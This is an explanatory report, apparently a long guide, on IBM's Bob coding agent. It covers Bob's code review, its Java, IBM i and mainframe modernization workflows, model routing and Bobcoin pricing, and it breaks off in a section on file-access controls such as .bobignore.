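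The model that reviews the code may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote it. They may even be the same model, and the developer cannot choose a different one because Bob has no model picker. Markus Eisele of IBM discusses the lack of a picker in RedMonk's *IBM Bob 2.0 Explained* (2026), an interview that IBM sponsored. As an invented example, suppose the writing model leaves 10 faults and the reviewing model catches 60 percent of the faults it is able to recognise. If it can recognise all 10, it catches 6 and 4 remain. If 5 of them come from a misunderstanding that both models share, it can recognise only the other 5, so it catches 3 and 7 remain. A reviewer's score on ordinary bugs can therefore overstate how well it reviews code from a similar model.

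False alarms also matter if review is already the bottleneck. If a developer spends two minutes on each of twelve findings, checking them takes 24 minutes, which could be longer than reading a small change unaided. IBM's launch post and review tutorial give no rate for missed faults or false alarms, so a team would have to measure both on its own changes, for example by running `/review` on old branches with known bugs.

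IBM's launch post says that "Bob does not replace human review" and gives Bob the mechanical part, so that people can concentrate on architecture and intent. In V2's workflows, automation likewise runs the tests and a person reads the diff before a commit. Bob's review is most useful to that person as a list of places to look. If Bob finds no problems, that is weak evidence that a change is safe, particularly if Bob wrote the code, its tests and the review from the same description of the job.

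## How does Bob modernize old Java, IBM i and mainframe software?

Modernization means moving old software to current languages, frameworks or platforms while keeping its business behaviour. This is hard because many organisations no longer have a description of that behaviour. APIS IT, a Croatian public provider of government computer services, had batch jobs from the early 1990s with little or no documentation and depended on what its staff remembered, according to IBM's customer case study *Unravelling the past, rebuilding the future, with Bob* (2026).

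IBM's Premium Packages for Java, IBM i and IBM Z each add ready-made workflows, platform-specific tools and reference material to the standard Bob agent.

### Why old systems are hard for a language model

Understanding a company's conventions and business rules is harder than learning the syntax of its old code. Ma and Rowe write in *Working with IBM i with IBM Bob* that a programmer can learn RPG's syntax in a week, but that the rules and conventions around it are in senior engineers' heads. On mainframes, much of the meaning is in short field names that a company made up decades ago. Muschal and colleagues give the examples C-M and M-CAP, which nobody could interpret from the code alone.

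IBM's *Context at mainframe scale*, a post from July 2026, describes a COBOL program that processes flight records and has two similarly named number fields. WK10-QUDISP holds one pilot's distance and resets to zero for the next pilot, while WK10-QUDIS adds up the distance for all pilots and never resets. Only WK10-QUDIS belongs in the program's final average, but a model could reasonably mistake the two fields for versions of the same distance.

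Dependencies are also hard to see from a few files. On IBM i, a program takes its field types from the database table, so lengthening a customer number from 10 to 12 digits affects every program that uses the table. Few companies keep a list of those programs. An agent that can read only a small part of an application has to select the relevant files before reading them, but developers often need its help to identify those files.

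As with RPG, models have had few public examples of mainframe code to learn from, because most of it is in private repositories. More public code would help a model learn the language, but not what C-M means at a particular insurer.

Bob's answers can vary even when only one is right. Planet Mainframe's *Beyond the Demo* (2026), a February test of Bob before its release, found that it sometimes gave identical code slightly different complexity values. An ordinary program that counts the decisions in a function would return the same number every time. The tester did not consider the fault critical, but advised keeping it in mind when using such figures for planning.

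### How workflows divide the work

IBM mainly addresses this variation with the workflow, a fixed sequence of steps that IBM has assigned in advance to software, a model or a person. Ordinary software scans dependencies and runs tests, since those jobs follow a set procedure. A model makes the code changes that need interpretation. A person approves the strategy and reads the changes before they are committed.

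A workflow engine runs the steps in order. It keeps a record of the finished steps and their results, so a later step can use an earlier analysis without repeating it. The engine also checks results along the way and stops on bad input. For example, one mainframe workflow generates a data dictionary, a glossary of a program's variables. A model in an ordinary chat might invent variables if it found none, but this workflow stops, according to Muschal and colleagues.

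Bob's skills also describe procedures, but only as text that the model is supposed to follow. In a workflow, a conventional program controls the order of the steps, so the model cannot end the job before the tests run.

The AI steps can still produce different code from one run to the next. The workflow only ensures that each version goes through the same build and review. When V2 came out, customers could run only the workflows that IBM supplied. IBM planned to let them write their own once early users had settled the programming interface.

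### Upgrading from Java 8 to Java 21

Java 8 came out in 2014, and many large companies still run it. An insurer, for example, might have a claims application with twelve modules.

The insurer first has to prepare the project. IBM's *Prerequisites* call for a project that compiles and has a valid configuration for Maven or Gradle, the two usual Java build tools. They also call for a backup, a Git repository with no uncommitted changes, and a separate branch for the upgrade. If the insurer can no longer build the application, someone has to repair it before the workflow can start.

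**Scan.** Ordinary software finds the current Java version, the frameworks and libraries in use, and how the modules depend on one another.

**Plan and approval.** Bob proposes several upgrade routes, such as Java 8 to 17 or 8 to 21, each with a difficulty rating and the problems to expect. The insurer also chooses whether to move at the same time to Jakarta EE, the current form of Java's enterprise libraries. Jakarta EE package names start with `jakarta` instead of `javax`, so the move affects files throughout an application. The insurer might approve Java 21 now and leave Jakarta EE for later, if its frameworks allow that.

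**Code changes.** OpenRewrite, the rule-based tool, makes the predictable changes. Its recipes are rules for replacing one pattern of code with another. Suppose the claims application converts attachments to text with a class that Java 9 removed:

```java
String text = new sun.misc.BASE64Encoder().encode(file);
```

A recipe can put in the supported equivalent wherever the old line occurs:

```java
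String text = Base64.getEncoder().encodeToString(file);
```

A recipe always produces the same result from the same code. Talekar and Taylor say that recipes complete 40 to 50 percent of an upgrade, but they don't say whether that is a share of lines, files or hours, or how many projects the figure comes from. If it is roughly right, at least half of an upgrade still depends on the model.

**Build.** Bob compiles the project and, as it does after a library upgrade, groups the errors by cause and repairs them. It works through one module at a time. If 200 errors all come from a library that renamed one method, the model gets them as a single problem. The model has instructions not to switch between `javax` and `jakarta` on its own, and not to move files just to make the code compile.

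**Tests.** An application can build successfully and still behave differently than it did before. In the example, the old encoder added a line break after every 76 characters, and the new one adds none. Both versions compile, but a partner's system that expects short lines could reject the file. A test that compares the old and new output for a long attachment would catch this. Talekar and Taylor advise teams with few tests to generate some before changing the Java version.

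Some differences between Java versions appear only with real data. Java 8 normally read text files in the operating system's encoding, while Java 18 and later use UTF-8 by default. On an old Windows server, the customer name Müller could be garbled after the upgrade, and tests that use only English names would still pass. A human reviewer who knows that the claims application exchanges files with older systems can look for this. Bob leaves a record of the upgrade with diagrams, task summaries and costs.

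Other companies use much the same method. Microsoft's *How the modernization workflow works* describes a tool for moving applications to the Azure cloud. The tool also combines AI with OpenRewrite, then builds the project, fixes errors and runs tests. IBM's advantage is more likely to be its knowledge of its own products, such as WebSphere.

### Liberty and user-interface conversions

WebSphere Application Server is IBM's long-established software for running Java business applications. Its successor, Liberty, starts faster and uses less memory. To move an application to Liberty, Bob needs a migration plan from another IBM tool, the Application Modernization Accelerator. The plan lists the necessary changes file by file, and Bob gives the model IBM's guidance for each type of change. Bob then builds the application, starts it on Liberty, reads the server logs and sends it test requests.

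Starting a converted application can reveal problems that remain after unit tests and builds. In a Liberty migration that Heidloff documents on a personal blog, Bob worked through its task list and ran unit tests and builds, but the converted application did not start. Bob found this in the final validation stage and got the application running after a few more rounds.

The user-interface workflow replaces pages built with older Java technologies such as JSP and Struts. Bob first lists every page, form, validation rule and data flow in `architecture.md`. It then turns the server code behind the pages into web services, leaves the database code unchanged, and rebuilds the screens in a framework such as React or Angular.

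Here the developer, rather than Bob, starts the application and confirms at the end of every phase that it works. Checking `architecture.md` closely before the conversion begins is worthwhile, because the new screen will probably omit any rule missing from the list, such as a maximum claim amount that the old form enforced.

### IBM i: working on source where it is stored

Most IBM i developers keep their source code on the IBM i machine, usually in a part of the system called QSYS. At first, Bob needed the code on the developer's computer or in a Git repository, so a developer had to export a program, work on it with Bob, copy it back and compile it there. Woodie (2026) reported in *Big Blue Unveils Bob Premium Pack For IBM i* that this frustrated early users.

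The Premium Package for IBM i removed that step in June. According to IBM's *Overview* of the package, Bob connects over SSH, an encrypted remote connection, through the Code for IBM i editor extension. It can read, search and write source in QSYS and run SQL statements and system commands. When a program fails to compile, the error goes into Bob's conversation, and the model can request a correction.

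The connection also gives Bob facts that may not be in the source files. If a developer types `/ERD` and the name of a database schema, Bob reads the tables and the links between them from the live system and draws a diagram. According to Ma and Rowe in *Premium Package for i is now available*, developers previously had to guess at this information.

The package also gives Bob knowledge of the platform. Woodie reported in July that it had about 40 skills and workflows and about 30 tools. IBM's *Skills* now lists about 60 skills, not counting workflows, on subjects from numbered indicators to database indexes. Bob can also search IBM's documentation for the customer's version of the system.

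### Converting RPG programs and table definitions

In fixed-form RPG, the position of a word on the line determines what it means. The operation, for instance, goes in columns 26 to 35. This invented example adds a payment to a customer's balance:

```text
     C     CUSTNO        CHAIN     CUSTMAST                           50
     C                   IF        *IN50 = *OFF
     C     BALANCE       ADD       AMOUNT        BALANCE
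     C                   UPDATE    CUSTREC
     C                   ENDIF
```

The first line looks up a customer by number. If there is no such customer, it turns on indicator 50, one of 99 numbered on/off switches. If the switch is off, the program adds the amount to the balance and saves the record. In free-form RPG, the same steps look like this:

```text
chain custno custmast;
if %found(custmast);
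  balance += amount;
  update custrec;
endif;
```

The new version is much easier to read and does the same thing in ordinary cases, but it could behave differently in two situations. It removes indicator 50, so if the screen definition uses that indicator to display "customer not found", the message would disappear. And if a total is too large for its field, the old `ADD` may drop the leading digits without an error, depending on a compiler setting, while the free-form line always raises an error.

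To convert a program, the developer selects the IBM i Developer mode, starts the RPG Modernization workflow and answers its questions. Bob can then generate unit tests for the result. A compiler would accept both versions, so the tests are useful here only if they cover a missing customer and a balance at the limit of its field.

IBM i also has an older language for defining database tables, DDS, in which column positions matter. Bob can convert these definitions to DDL, the part of SQL that defines tables. The definition of a balance with nine digits, two of them after the decimal point, changes from `BALANCE 9P 2` to `BALANCE DECIMAL(9, 2)`. The table can then use more of SQL's features, and developers trained on other databases can read its definition.

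Converting a table from DDS to SQL can also make it stricter. A table defined in DDS can accept invalid data in a number field, and the error appears only when a program reads it, whereas an SQL table rejects the data when a program tries to write it. A faulty program that has run for years may therefore start failing after a correct conversion, so it makes sense to check the existing data first.

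These conversions don't show which other programs use a table. IBM (2026) announced Understand for IBM i on 6 October, calling it "a new application intelligence feature". The name and description suggest that it does for IBM i what Z Understand, IBM's analysis platform, already does for mainframes. That would help the developer lengthening the customer number, who needs a reliable list of affected programs.

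### IBM Z: turning source code into a repository

Z Understand reads an application's source code much as a compiler does, but produces a database of facts about the code instead of a runnable program. It has scanners for COBOL, PL/I (another old business language), assembler, and JCL, the scripts that tell a mainframe which programs to run and which files to give them. It also reads job schedulers' timetables. Muschal and colleagues say it handles more than 10,000 programs.

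The repository records which program calls which, how data moves between fields, and which databases and files each program uses. Z Understand runs on a server with access to all the source code. Bob can also run the same scanners on the files in a developer's workspace, which is quicker to set up but covers only those files.

When a developer asks a question, Bob first queries the repository, then reads the source code of the programs the query returns. IBM supplies ready-made queries for common questions. For others, the model writes its own, because a question such as "what would break if this field changed?" often leads to several smaller ones.

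### Which programs write to this field?

Suppose a bank wants to change how it stores credit limits and needs a list of every program that writes to the field `ACCT-LIMIT`. The bank and its code are imaginary. The programs share this record definition:

```cobol
01  ACCT-REC.
    05  ACCT-NO         PIC 9(8).
    05  ACCT-LIMIT      PIC 9(7).
    05  LIMIT-PARTS REDEFINES ACCT-LIMIT.
        10  LIMIT-HIGH  PIC 9(3).
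        10  LIMIT-LOW   PIC 9(4).
```

The account number is in bytes 1 to 8 and the limit is in bytes 9 to 15. `REDEFINES` gives the same bytes a second set of names, so a program that changes `LIMIT-LOW` also changes the last four digits of the limit.

In a free search, the model uses `grep` to look for `ACCT-LIMIT` and gets a mixture of lines that read the field and lines that write to it. It can sort those out by reading them. The larger problem is programs that change the field without naming it:

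| Program | Statement that changes the limit | Search for `ACCT-LIMIT` | Query on bytes 9 to 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SETLIMIT | `MOVE NEW-LIMIT TO ACCT-LIMIT` | Finds it | Finds it |
| LOADACCT | `MOVE INPUT-REC TO ACCT-REC` | Misses it | Finds it |
| ROUNDLIM | `MOVE ZERO TO LIMIT-LOW` | Misses it | Finds it |
| CHKRISK | `MOVE ZERO TO LK-LIMIT`, on a record that another program passes to it | Misses it | Finds it if the scanner can identify the call |

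A good model may also search for the second set of names and for statements that copy a whole record. But it has to identify each possibility, and it may not do so every time.

With the repository, the model can instead ask for every statement that writes to any part of bytes 9 to 15. Written in SQL for readability, with invented table and column names, the query might be:

```sql
SELECT program, line
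FROM writes
WHERE record = 'ACCT-REC'
  AND first_byte <= 15
  AND last_byte >= 9;
```

LOADACCT writes to bytes 1 to 15 and ROUNDLIM writes to bytes 12 to 15, so both meet the conditions. This works because Z Understand records redefinitions and memory positions.

IBM's July post explains this method but doesn't measure its accuracy. Muschal and colleagues give figures for a related question, which is which programs call a date utility named N991DATE. According to the metadata, 30 of the application's 233 programs call it. A leading model searching freely first reported 13, then 29 when asked about dynamic calls, where the program name is in a variable. It missed one program because the file's name differed from the program's. The next day it reported 31 because it included a program that mentions N991DATE but never calls it.

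The later answers were each off by only one, but that is enough to cause trouble if the missing program runs the month-end accounts. This is also just one question about one application, and IBM chose it. The figure of 30 comes from IBM's own metadata, so the comparison only shows how far free search departs from that metadata. Testing the metadata itself would require an independent check of the 233 programs.

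### What the query settles, and what depends on the model

If the same query runs twice on an unchanged repository, it returns the same programs. The query covers everything that Z Understand scanned, regardless of the number of programs, and only the matching rows take up space in Bob's context window.

The list is complete only if the repository is, and a scan from last month lacks the programs that the bank added last week. Even an up-to-date scan can't find the name "CHKRISK" in the source if the calling program gets it from a settings file at run time. Customers can supply rules that connect such calls to their real targets, and Bob can collect traces from IBM's debugger that show which programs ran. A trace covers only what happened during that run, so it could miss a call made once a year.

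The model also writes the query. The one above is limited to `ACCT-REC`, but other programs may define the same file under another name. In a sample application from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, for its own mainframe tool, 11 COBOL programs refer to one account file by five different names. A query that followed only one name would give the same incomplete answer every time. The bank should check what Bob searched for as well as what it found, and first try it on a field where the bank already knows which programs write to it.

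Bob then has to interpret the results. The repository can show that ROUNDLIM sets the last four digits to zero, but not whether the bank still wants that. The model may suggest a reason based on the surrounding code, but someone who knows the business has to confirm it.

### Adding business meaning and rewriting COBOL

The data dictionary explains variables with unclear names, such as WK10-QUDIS. A large company may have billions of variables, so Bob generates descriptions for only the most important ones. Ordinary analysis ranks the variables by how often a program uses them, whether they affect its decisions and whether they reach a database or file. Muschal and colleagues found that defining the top 10 to 20 variables in each program was enough to improve understanding noticeably, though they give no measurements. A confidence score filters out weak descriptions, and developers can correct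 the rest.

The mainframe package also uses fixed rules for questions with definite answers. In RedMonk's IBM-sponsored interview *Bob for IBM Z* (2026), IBM's Rich Larin discusses Z Code Scan, a rule-based check that finds problems Bob can then fix.

With this information, a company can modernize a mainframe program without abandoning COBOL. The refactoring workflow looks for a self-contained piece of business logic, such as an interest calculation, lists its dependencies and moves it into a separate program that other software can call. IBM's *Overview* of the mainframe package also lists workflows for documenting programs, extracting business rules and improving performance.

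Bob can also rewrite COBOL as Java, where small differences in arithmetic matter. If an interest calculation gives 12.345 and the COBOL field has two decimal places, COBOL stores 12.34 unless the programmer asked for rounding. A Java version that rounds in the usual way would store 12.35. Across a million accounts, about half would differ by one cent:

1,000,000 × 0.5 × $0.01 = $5,000 for each calculation run

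To catch such differences, Bob generates test cases from the COBOL program's behaviour and runs them against the Java version. The test cases have to include amounts like this one, with 12.34 as the expected result, because a calculation that comes to exactly 12.30 would pass even if the difference were present.

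## How does Bob choose an AI model, and what does it cost?

Bob's model router chooses among several suppliers' models, and developers have no model picker to make the choice themselves. IBM presents the router mainly as a way to save money, since the strongest models are expensive and much of a programmer's work doesn't need them.

### Which models Bob uses

IBM says Bob uses Anthropic's Claude, models from the French company Mistral and IBM's own Granite family. Bob also has specialised models for reasoning about code, security work and predicting a programmer's next edit. *The Rise of Multi-Model Engineering* (2026), a comparison of coding tools by a developer who has worked at IBM, takes this list from IBM's launch release. At the end of July, its author found no public record of exactly which models were active at a given time.

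At launch, IBM said the router matches each task to a model based on accuracy, performance and cost. It can send simpler tasks to lighter models and harder tasks to more capable ones. In a 4 November post, *How the Bob model router works*, IBM says Bob groups its models into tiers and sends each task to a suitable one. The Bob team also decides which new models to add.

Tiers simplify routing, because the router only has to estimate how capable a model the task needs. They should also let IBM replace a model with a newer one in the same tier without changing anything the developer sees. A good score on a public benchmark would be a weak reason for replacing a model, since the new one also has to work well with Bob's own tools and instructions.

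### How a router can judge a task

*Smart routing for AI applications* (Lambert, 2026), a post on a personal blog, describes four kinds of routing. A router can follow fixed rules, use a small trained classifier, ask a language model to judge the request, or send everything to a cheap model first and escalate if the answer isn't good enough. Bob seems to use fixed rules for its subagents, because an "explore" subagent always gets a lighter model, however hard the search turns out to be. For the main agent, IBM had not disclosed by the end of July how Bob judges complexity, how it weighs quality against cost, or whether the model can change during a task.

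The difficulty of a coding task is hard to judge from the request alone. If a developer tells Bob, "Customers are being logged out too early," the cause could be one wrong number in a settings file or a fault in how four modules share login data. In *SWE-Router*, Son, Yoon and colleagues (2026) argue that any router that reads only the task description will therefore make some errors, however well its developers train it. Their router lets a cheap model explore the code for a few turns, reads the record of what it did, and then either lets it continue or hands the task to a stronger model. They prove that an ideal router never chooses worse with this record than without it, and chooses better whenever the exploration is informative.

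However, Eisele (2026), who works at IBM, points out in *Automatic Model Routing and Why I Want a Say* that the stronger model in this system restarts from the original request, so the cheap model's exploratory turns are an extra cost.

Short messages can also mislead a router. A developer's "yes, go ahead" looks trivial but may approve a change to a live database. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, has a router that scores each request for complexity, ambiguity, stakes and dependence on context. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway, Picking a Model per Request* (2026) reports that practitioners questioned how well this router tracks the stakes in a long agent session.

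Changing models in the middle of a conversation also adds to the cost. Suppliers often charge less for text that a model has recently processed, because they keep the intermediate results in a cache. A different model can't use those results and has to process the whole conversation from the start. GitHub Copilot therefore switches models only at natural breaks in the cache, according to *The Rise of Multi-Model Engineering*.

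### What a 40 percent saving would require

IBM says on its product page that Bob can "reduce AI compute spend by ~40%" by routing each task to the right model and avoiding overuse, rework and inefficient execution. A simple formula shows what routing alone would have to achieve to save that much.

Let the cost of doing all the work on a strong model be 1. The router sends a share p of the work to a cheaper model, which costs r times as much as the strong one. Some of the cheap model's work isn't good enough, and the strong model has to redo a fraction f of it. The total has three parts:

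- 1 − p for the work that stays with the strong model
- p × r for the cheap model's work
- p × f for the work that the strong model redoes

Together, they give:

relative cost = (1 − p) + p(r + f)

Suppose 100 tasks would cost $1 each on the strong model, with p = 0.5, r = 0.1 and f = 0.1. The strong model does 50 tasks for $50. The cheap model does the other 50 at 10 cents each, for $5. Five of those fail, and the strong model redoes them for another $5. The total is $60 instead of $100, the 40 percent saving IBM claims.

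The saving equals p(1 − r − f), so a saving of 40 percent requires p to be 0.4 ÷ (1 − r − f). The result depends heavily on the price gap. Lambert gives prices per million output tokens of $0.50 for Claude Haiku 5.5, $10 for Claude Sonnet and $20 for Claude Opus. Measured against Opus, r is then 0.025 for Haiku and 0.5 for Sonnet. The table shows how much of the work would have to go to the cheaper model:

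| Cheaper model's relative cost (r) | Nothing redone | 10% redone | 30% redone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 (Haiku against Opus) | 41% | 46% | 59% |
| 0.1 | 44% | 50% | 67% |
| 0.5 (Sonnet against Opus) | 80% | 100% | Impossible |

Bob could reach 40 percent by moving a little under half of the work to a very cheap model, even if a tenth of that work failed. With a mid-priced model, it would have to move all of the work. These ratios are approximate for a coding agent, which reads far more text than it writes, and a weaker model may need more turns to finish the same job.

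The share p also has to be a share of cost, not of requests. If half of a team's requests are simple but account for only a fifth of its spending, p is 0.2. With r and f both at 0.1, the saving falls to 16 percent.

### Forty percent less than what?

IBM gives no baseline for its figure. The most favourable one would be a team that runs everything on the most expensive model. Suppose instead the developers already choose models themselves and send 30 percent of the work to one with r = 0.1 and f = 0.1. Their relative cost is 0.76. A router that lowers it to 0.60 saves them 21 percent, compared with 40 percent for a team that had used only the most expensive model.

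It's also unclear how much of the claimed 40 percent comes from routing. IBM includes less rework in its claim, and ITPro's *IBM targets AI cost optimization with updates to Bob developer tool* describes subagents as another way to reduce costs.

Two vendors' published tests of their own routers make a saving of that size believable. In Cloudflare's test, its router cost a third as much as Claude Opus 5.5, but its success rate was ten points lower. If somebody spotted the ten extra failures in every hundred tasks and reran them on Opus, the total would rise to only about 43 percent of Opus's cost. In LiteLLM's *Auto Routing Benchmark*, a router that sorted requests by meaning saved about 58 percent, and its answers won 46.8 percent of comparisons with the strongest model's. A second router, which scored complexity by fixed rules, won only 41.5 percent at the same cost and did not do significantly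 better than a control that shuffled the choices. A router can cut the bill just by using cheap models more often, so a better measure of a router is how much quality it keeps.

Failures are harder to spot in practice than in a benchmark. tianpan.co's *Your Model Router Is a Load Balancer That Cannot See the Load* (2026) explains that a badly routed request produces a slightly worse answer but no error message. To check whether the cheap model was good enough, a company would have to run the same request on both models. The formula counts only work that somebody noticed was faulty and redid, so undetected faults lower f and make the router look cheaper than it is.

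The formula also omits the developer's time. If each of the five failed tasks in the example took a developer ten minutes at $60 an hour, that would add $50, more than the $40 the router saved. Eisele similarly argues that repeated explanations and corrections can use up the saving, and wants to compare the cost of reaching an acceptable change.

IBM pays to run the models and customers pay IBM in Bobcoins, so either could keep the savings when Bob uses a cheaper model. *The Rise of Multi-Model Engineering* asks whether a router like this serves the customer's outcome, the platform's profit margin or both. IBM's documentation implies that Bob charges fewer Bobcoins whenever it uses a cheaper model, which would benefit the customer, but a customer who can't see which model ran can't check this.

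### Bobcoins

According to IBM's *Bobcoins*, one Bobcoin is a standardised amount of computing, and the number of coins an action uses depends on the resources it needs. Bob converts tokens into coins automatically. IBM says it uses coins because token prices vary by model, so a token count would be a poor guide to the bill when the router switches between models.

IBM doesn't say how many tokens a Bobcoin buys. Before the launch, a customer wrote in IBM Community's *IBM BOB subscription pricing and signup* (2026) that 160 Bobcoins came to 80 million tokens, or 500,000 tokens per coin. This figure is unconfirmed, and no single rate can be right for every model. At that rate, a task of 40 turns at 28,000 tokens each would use 1.12 million tokens and cost roughly 2.2 Bobcoins, or 90 cents on the Pro plan.

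### Plans and prices

The table shows what the September increase added to each individual plan and to the free trial. The current allowances come from IBM's *Pricing*, and the earlier ones from the June version of IBM's *Pricing*:

| Plan | Price per month | Bobcoins before | Bobcoins now | Price per coin now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial (30 days) | Free | 40 | 50 | None |
| Pro | $20 | 40 | 50 | $0.40 |
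| Pro+ | $60 | 160 | 180 | $0.33 |
| Ultra | $200 | 500 | 1,000 | $0.20 |

Ultra subscribers gained far more than the others because their allowance doubled, while the Pro+ allowance rose by an eighth. The extra coins buy proportionally more work only if Bob still charges the same number of coins for the same work as it did before September.

Subscribers who run out of coins can switch on overage, which costs $0.50 per extra coin up to a limit they set. Once on, it can't be switched off until the month ends, when it switches off automatically. Above 130 coins a month, Pro+ is cheaper than Pro with overage, and above 460, Ultra is cheaper than Pro+ with overage.

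Few public reports show how long the coins last. One user on IBM Community (2026) wrote in April that three hours of "rather low activity" had used 8 coins, or 20 percent of the trial allowance at the time. Somebody who worked at that pace for 160 hours a month would use about 430 coins, more than twice the current Pro+ allowance. This is one person's experience of V1, and much of it was spent setting up an outside tool, so other people's use could be very different.

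Unused monthly coins expire. A customer on the IBM Ideas Portal, where customers propose changes to IBM products, asked IBM to let unused coins build up to a total of at least 200 over quiet periods such as summer holidays. The visible reply only asked the customer to resubmit the idea under the right product.

Large organisations buy the Enterprise plan, which has an annual contract and custom pricing. IBM lists packs of 1,000 coins at $500, valid for a year, or $550 if bought as overage. At list price, an Enterprise coin costs two and a half times as much as an Ultra coin. The plan also includes team management, priority support and the option to run Bob on the company's own machines.

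The Premium Packages cost extra on every plan. Java Modernization and DevSecOps are $20 a month each, and the IBM i package is $40, so an IBM i developer on Pro pays $60 a month in total. The IBM Z package is available only to Enterprise customers on an annual contract. In *What's New with IBM-i BOB v2.0?*, a blogger who already paid $200 a month for Ultra complained about having to add another $40, because the higher plans bring more coins but no extra features. Until the end of 2026, new subscribers get the first month of the Java or IBM i package free.

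IBM says its prices are indicative, vary by country and exclude taxes. In June, IT Jungle (2026) reported monthly support fees of $3 on Pro and $9 on Pro+, which aren't on IBM's current price list. The total at checkout may therefore differ from the listed price.

### What Bobalytics measures

In its July announcement, IBM (2026) described Bobalytics, a dashboard in the Enterprise plan, as a way to monitor consumption, allocate resources and maintain oversight. Administrators on that plan allocate a shared pool of Bobcoins and set spending limits for individual users, according to IBM's *Plan overview*. Bobalytics can show them which teams use the most coins and whether the pool will last until the next purchase.

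*The Rise of Multi-Model Engineering* lists productivity and quality among the information that Bobalytics provides. A dashboard can count activity and collect the results of automatic checks, but it can't establish whether the software does what it was supposed to do. The shop discount that wrongly excluded orders of exactly 100 dollars passed its tests, so a dashboard wouldn't show the error.

In *IBM Bob gets multi agent muscle and a cost dashboard*, a commentator named Ashley says that engineering leaders should now look at the "cost per completed, verified task". An invented comparison shows how far this can differ from simple consumption. Team A spends 400 Bobcoins on 50 changes and later has to undo 20 of them. Team B spends 450 on 50 changes and undoes 5. By cost per change, Team A looks better, at 8 coins against 9. By cost per change that lasted, Team B wins:

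Team A: 400 ÷ 30 = 13.3 coins

Team B: 450 ÷ 45 = 10 coins

To make this calculation, a company has to combine the spending data with its own records of reviews, reversals and incidents. It also has to wait, since some faults take months to appear.

### Should customers be able to choose the model, or see it?

IBM's ideas portal received two requests about the router on 11 August 2026. In IBM Ideas Portal's *Allow administrators/users to mandate a specific model* (2026), an unnamed user asks for rules that mandate a model for an organisation, a project, a repository or a single task. A bank could then require an approved model for sensitive code and let the router choose for the rest. The other request, IBM Ideas Portal's *Provide model-level traceability for every IBM Bob task* (2026), is for Bob to show the model and version behind each task, both on screen and in audit logs. Both requests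 were still marked "Submitted" in mid-August.

The argument for letting the router choose the model is that most developers don't want to compare models for every task, and what they know about models goes out of date each time a supplier releases a new one. IBM can make that comparison once for everybody. Both requests describe automatic selection as a strength, and the user who wants to mandate models would still keep it as the default. Profound Logic's *Why the Right AI Model for Your RPG Codebase* agrees that no single model is best for every RPG task, but criticizes platforms such as Bob for hiding the choice of model from the people who depend on it. Profound Logic sells competing tools for IBM i, so it has a commercial interest in making this criticism.

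IBM has only partly met the request for control. Since 30 September, companies that host Bob themselves have had more say over its models, as Mishra and Sundaresan announced. That doesn't help a customer who uses IBM's online service and wants a particular model for one difficult investigation. Eisele, who works at IBM, also wants this kind of influence when an investigation gets stuck.

The request for traceability is harder to argue against, because showing the model's name wouldn't interfere with the router. IBM says Bob Shell makes an agent's actions traceable, but a record of actions doesn't identify the model that produced them. Without the model's name, a company can't tell whether the same model wrote and reviewed a change, or whether a run of bad answers began when IBM replaced a model. It also can't estimate p or f, so it can't test the 40 percent claim on its own work. Microsoft's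 *Model router in Foundry Models* (2026) shows that a supplier can offer more, since customers there can steer requests and evaluate cost and quality on their own workload.

### Model choice in rival tools

*The Rise of Multi-Model Engineering* compared the public documentation of several coding tools on 30 July 2026:

| Tool | Models | Who chooses | Can the user see the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
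| IBM Bob | Several suppliers | Bob's router | Not clearly documented |
| GitHub Copilot | Several suppliers | A router, or the user on some plans | Yes |
| Claude Code | Anthropic's Claude | The user or an administrator | Yes, from the settings or session |
| OpenAI Codex | Mainly OpenAI's | The user, through settings | Yes, from the settings or session |

Copilot is the closest to Bob, but it shows which model answered, and GitHub has publicly described its router, HyDRA. HyDRA first identifies the models that are good enough for a task, based on factors such as reasoning depth and debugging difficulty, and then chooses among them. GitHub doesn't publish the full decision process either. Since June, users on Copilot's free and student plans have also been unable to choose a model manually.

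Claude Code lets a team assign different Claude models to different subagents. A company can place a gateway, a separate program that forwards requests, between Claude Code and other suppliers' models, but must then maintain the routing itself. Codex can connect to models on other servers or on the developer's own computer, but its documentation described no router that chose among rival suppliers. Bob requires less work from its users than either tool but gives them less control over the choice of model.

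### Dependence on the platform

Bob uses models from several suppliers, so IBM can replace a model that becomes expensive or falls behind. This makes customers less dependent on Anthropic or Mistral but more dependent on IBM, which controls the router, the workflows and the billing.

On 18 June 2026, Google stopped serving Gemini CLI, another terminal-based coding agent, to free users and to individual subscribers on two paid plans, and moved them to a different tool. Google's models were still available, but these developers lost the program they had built their work around. IBM's customers have had a milder disruption, with the move from watsonx Code Assistant to Bob and the end of V1 in September.

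A team can limit the risk by keeping as much as possible in formats that other tools can read. Tests, Markdown plans and the project description in `agents.md` are ordinary files in the repository that would still be useful with another agent. IBM's ready-made workflows would be harder to transfer, and they may be the main reason to stay for a company that bought Bob to modernize COBOL or RPG.

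## What control does a company have over Bob, and where can it run?

Bob can edit files and run commands, so it can also delete the wrong files or run the wrong command. Some of its controls block such actions in software, while others are only instructions that the model may fail to follow. The controls apply at different points in a task, from limiting what Bob can read to letting a developer undo its changes.

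### Files Bob may not read

A developer lists off-limits files in `.bobignore`, a text file in the project's top folder. It uses the same patterns as `.gitignore`, which lists the files that Git should leave out of a project's history. For the customer portal, it might contain:

```text
.env
secrets/
*.key
```

The first line covers a file that often holds passwords, the second a whole folder, and the third every file ending in `.key`. Bob's tools skip anything that matches. A line that starts with an exclamation mark makes an exception to an earlier pattern, so a mistake there can expose a file the developer meant to hide.

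IBM's *Security guidelines* warn that `.bobignore` applies only to files in the current workspace and that some write operations might bypass it. They also say that it doesn't create a system-level sandbox, a barrier that the operating system maintains around a program. A terminal command normally runs with the developer's own access rights, so it may print `.env` even when `.bobignore` stops Bob's `read_file` tool from opening that file. It is safer to keep production passwords off the machine where Bob works. IBM advises developers never to give Bob secrets directly, and to use credentials that expire and carry only the permissions a task needs.

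IBM's instructions differ on when a change to the file takes effect. The current guidelines give about 30 seconds, but *Mengabaikan file*, an August edition of the Bob Shell guide in Indonesian, calls for a restart. A developer can check whether a change has taken effect by adding a harmless file to the list and asking Bob to read that file.

Since August, Bob has also asked whether to trust a folder when a developer first opens it. In an untrusted folder, it suspends the project's own settings, rules, skills and MCP servers. This protects developers who download code from strangers, because a project can contain configuration files for Bob.

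### Rules the model may overlook

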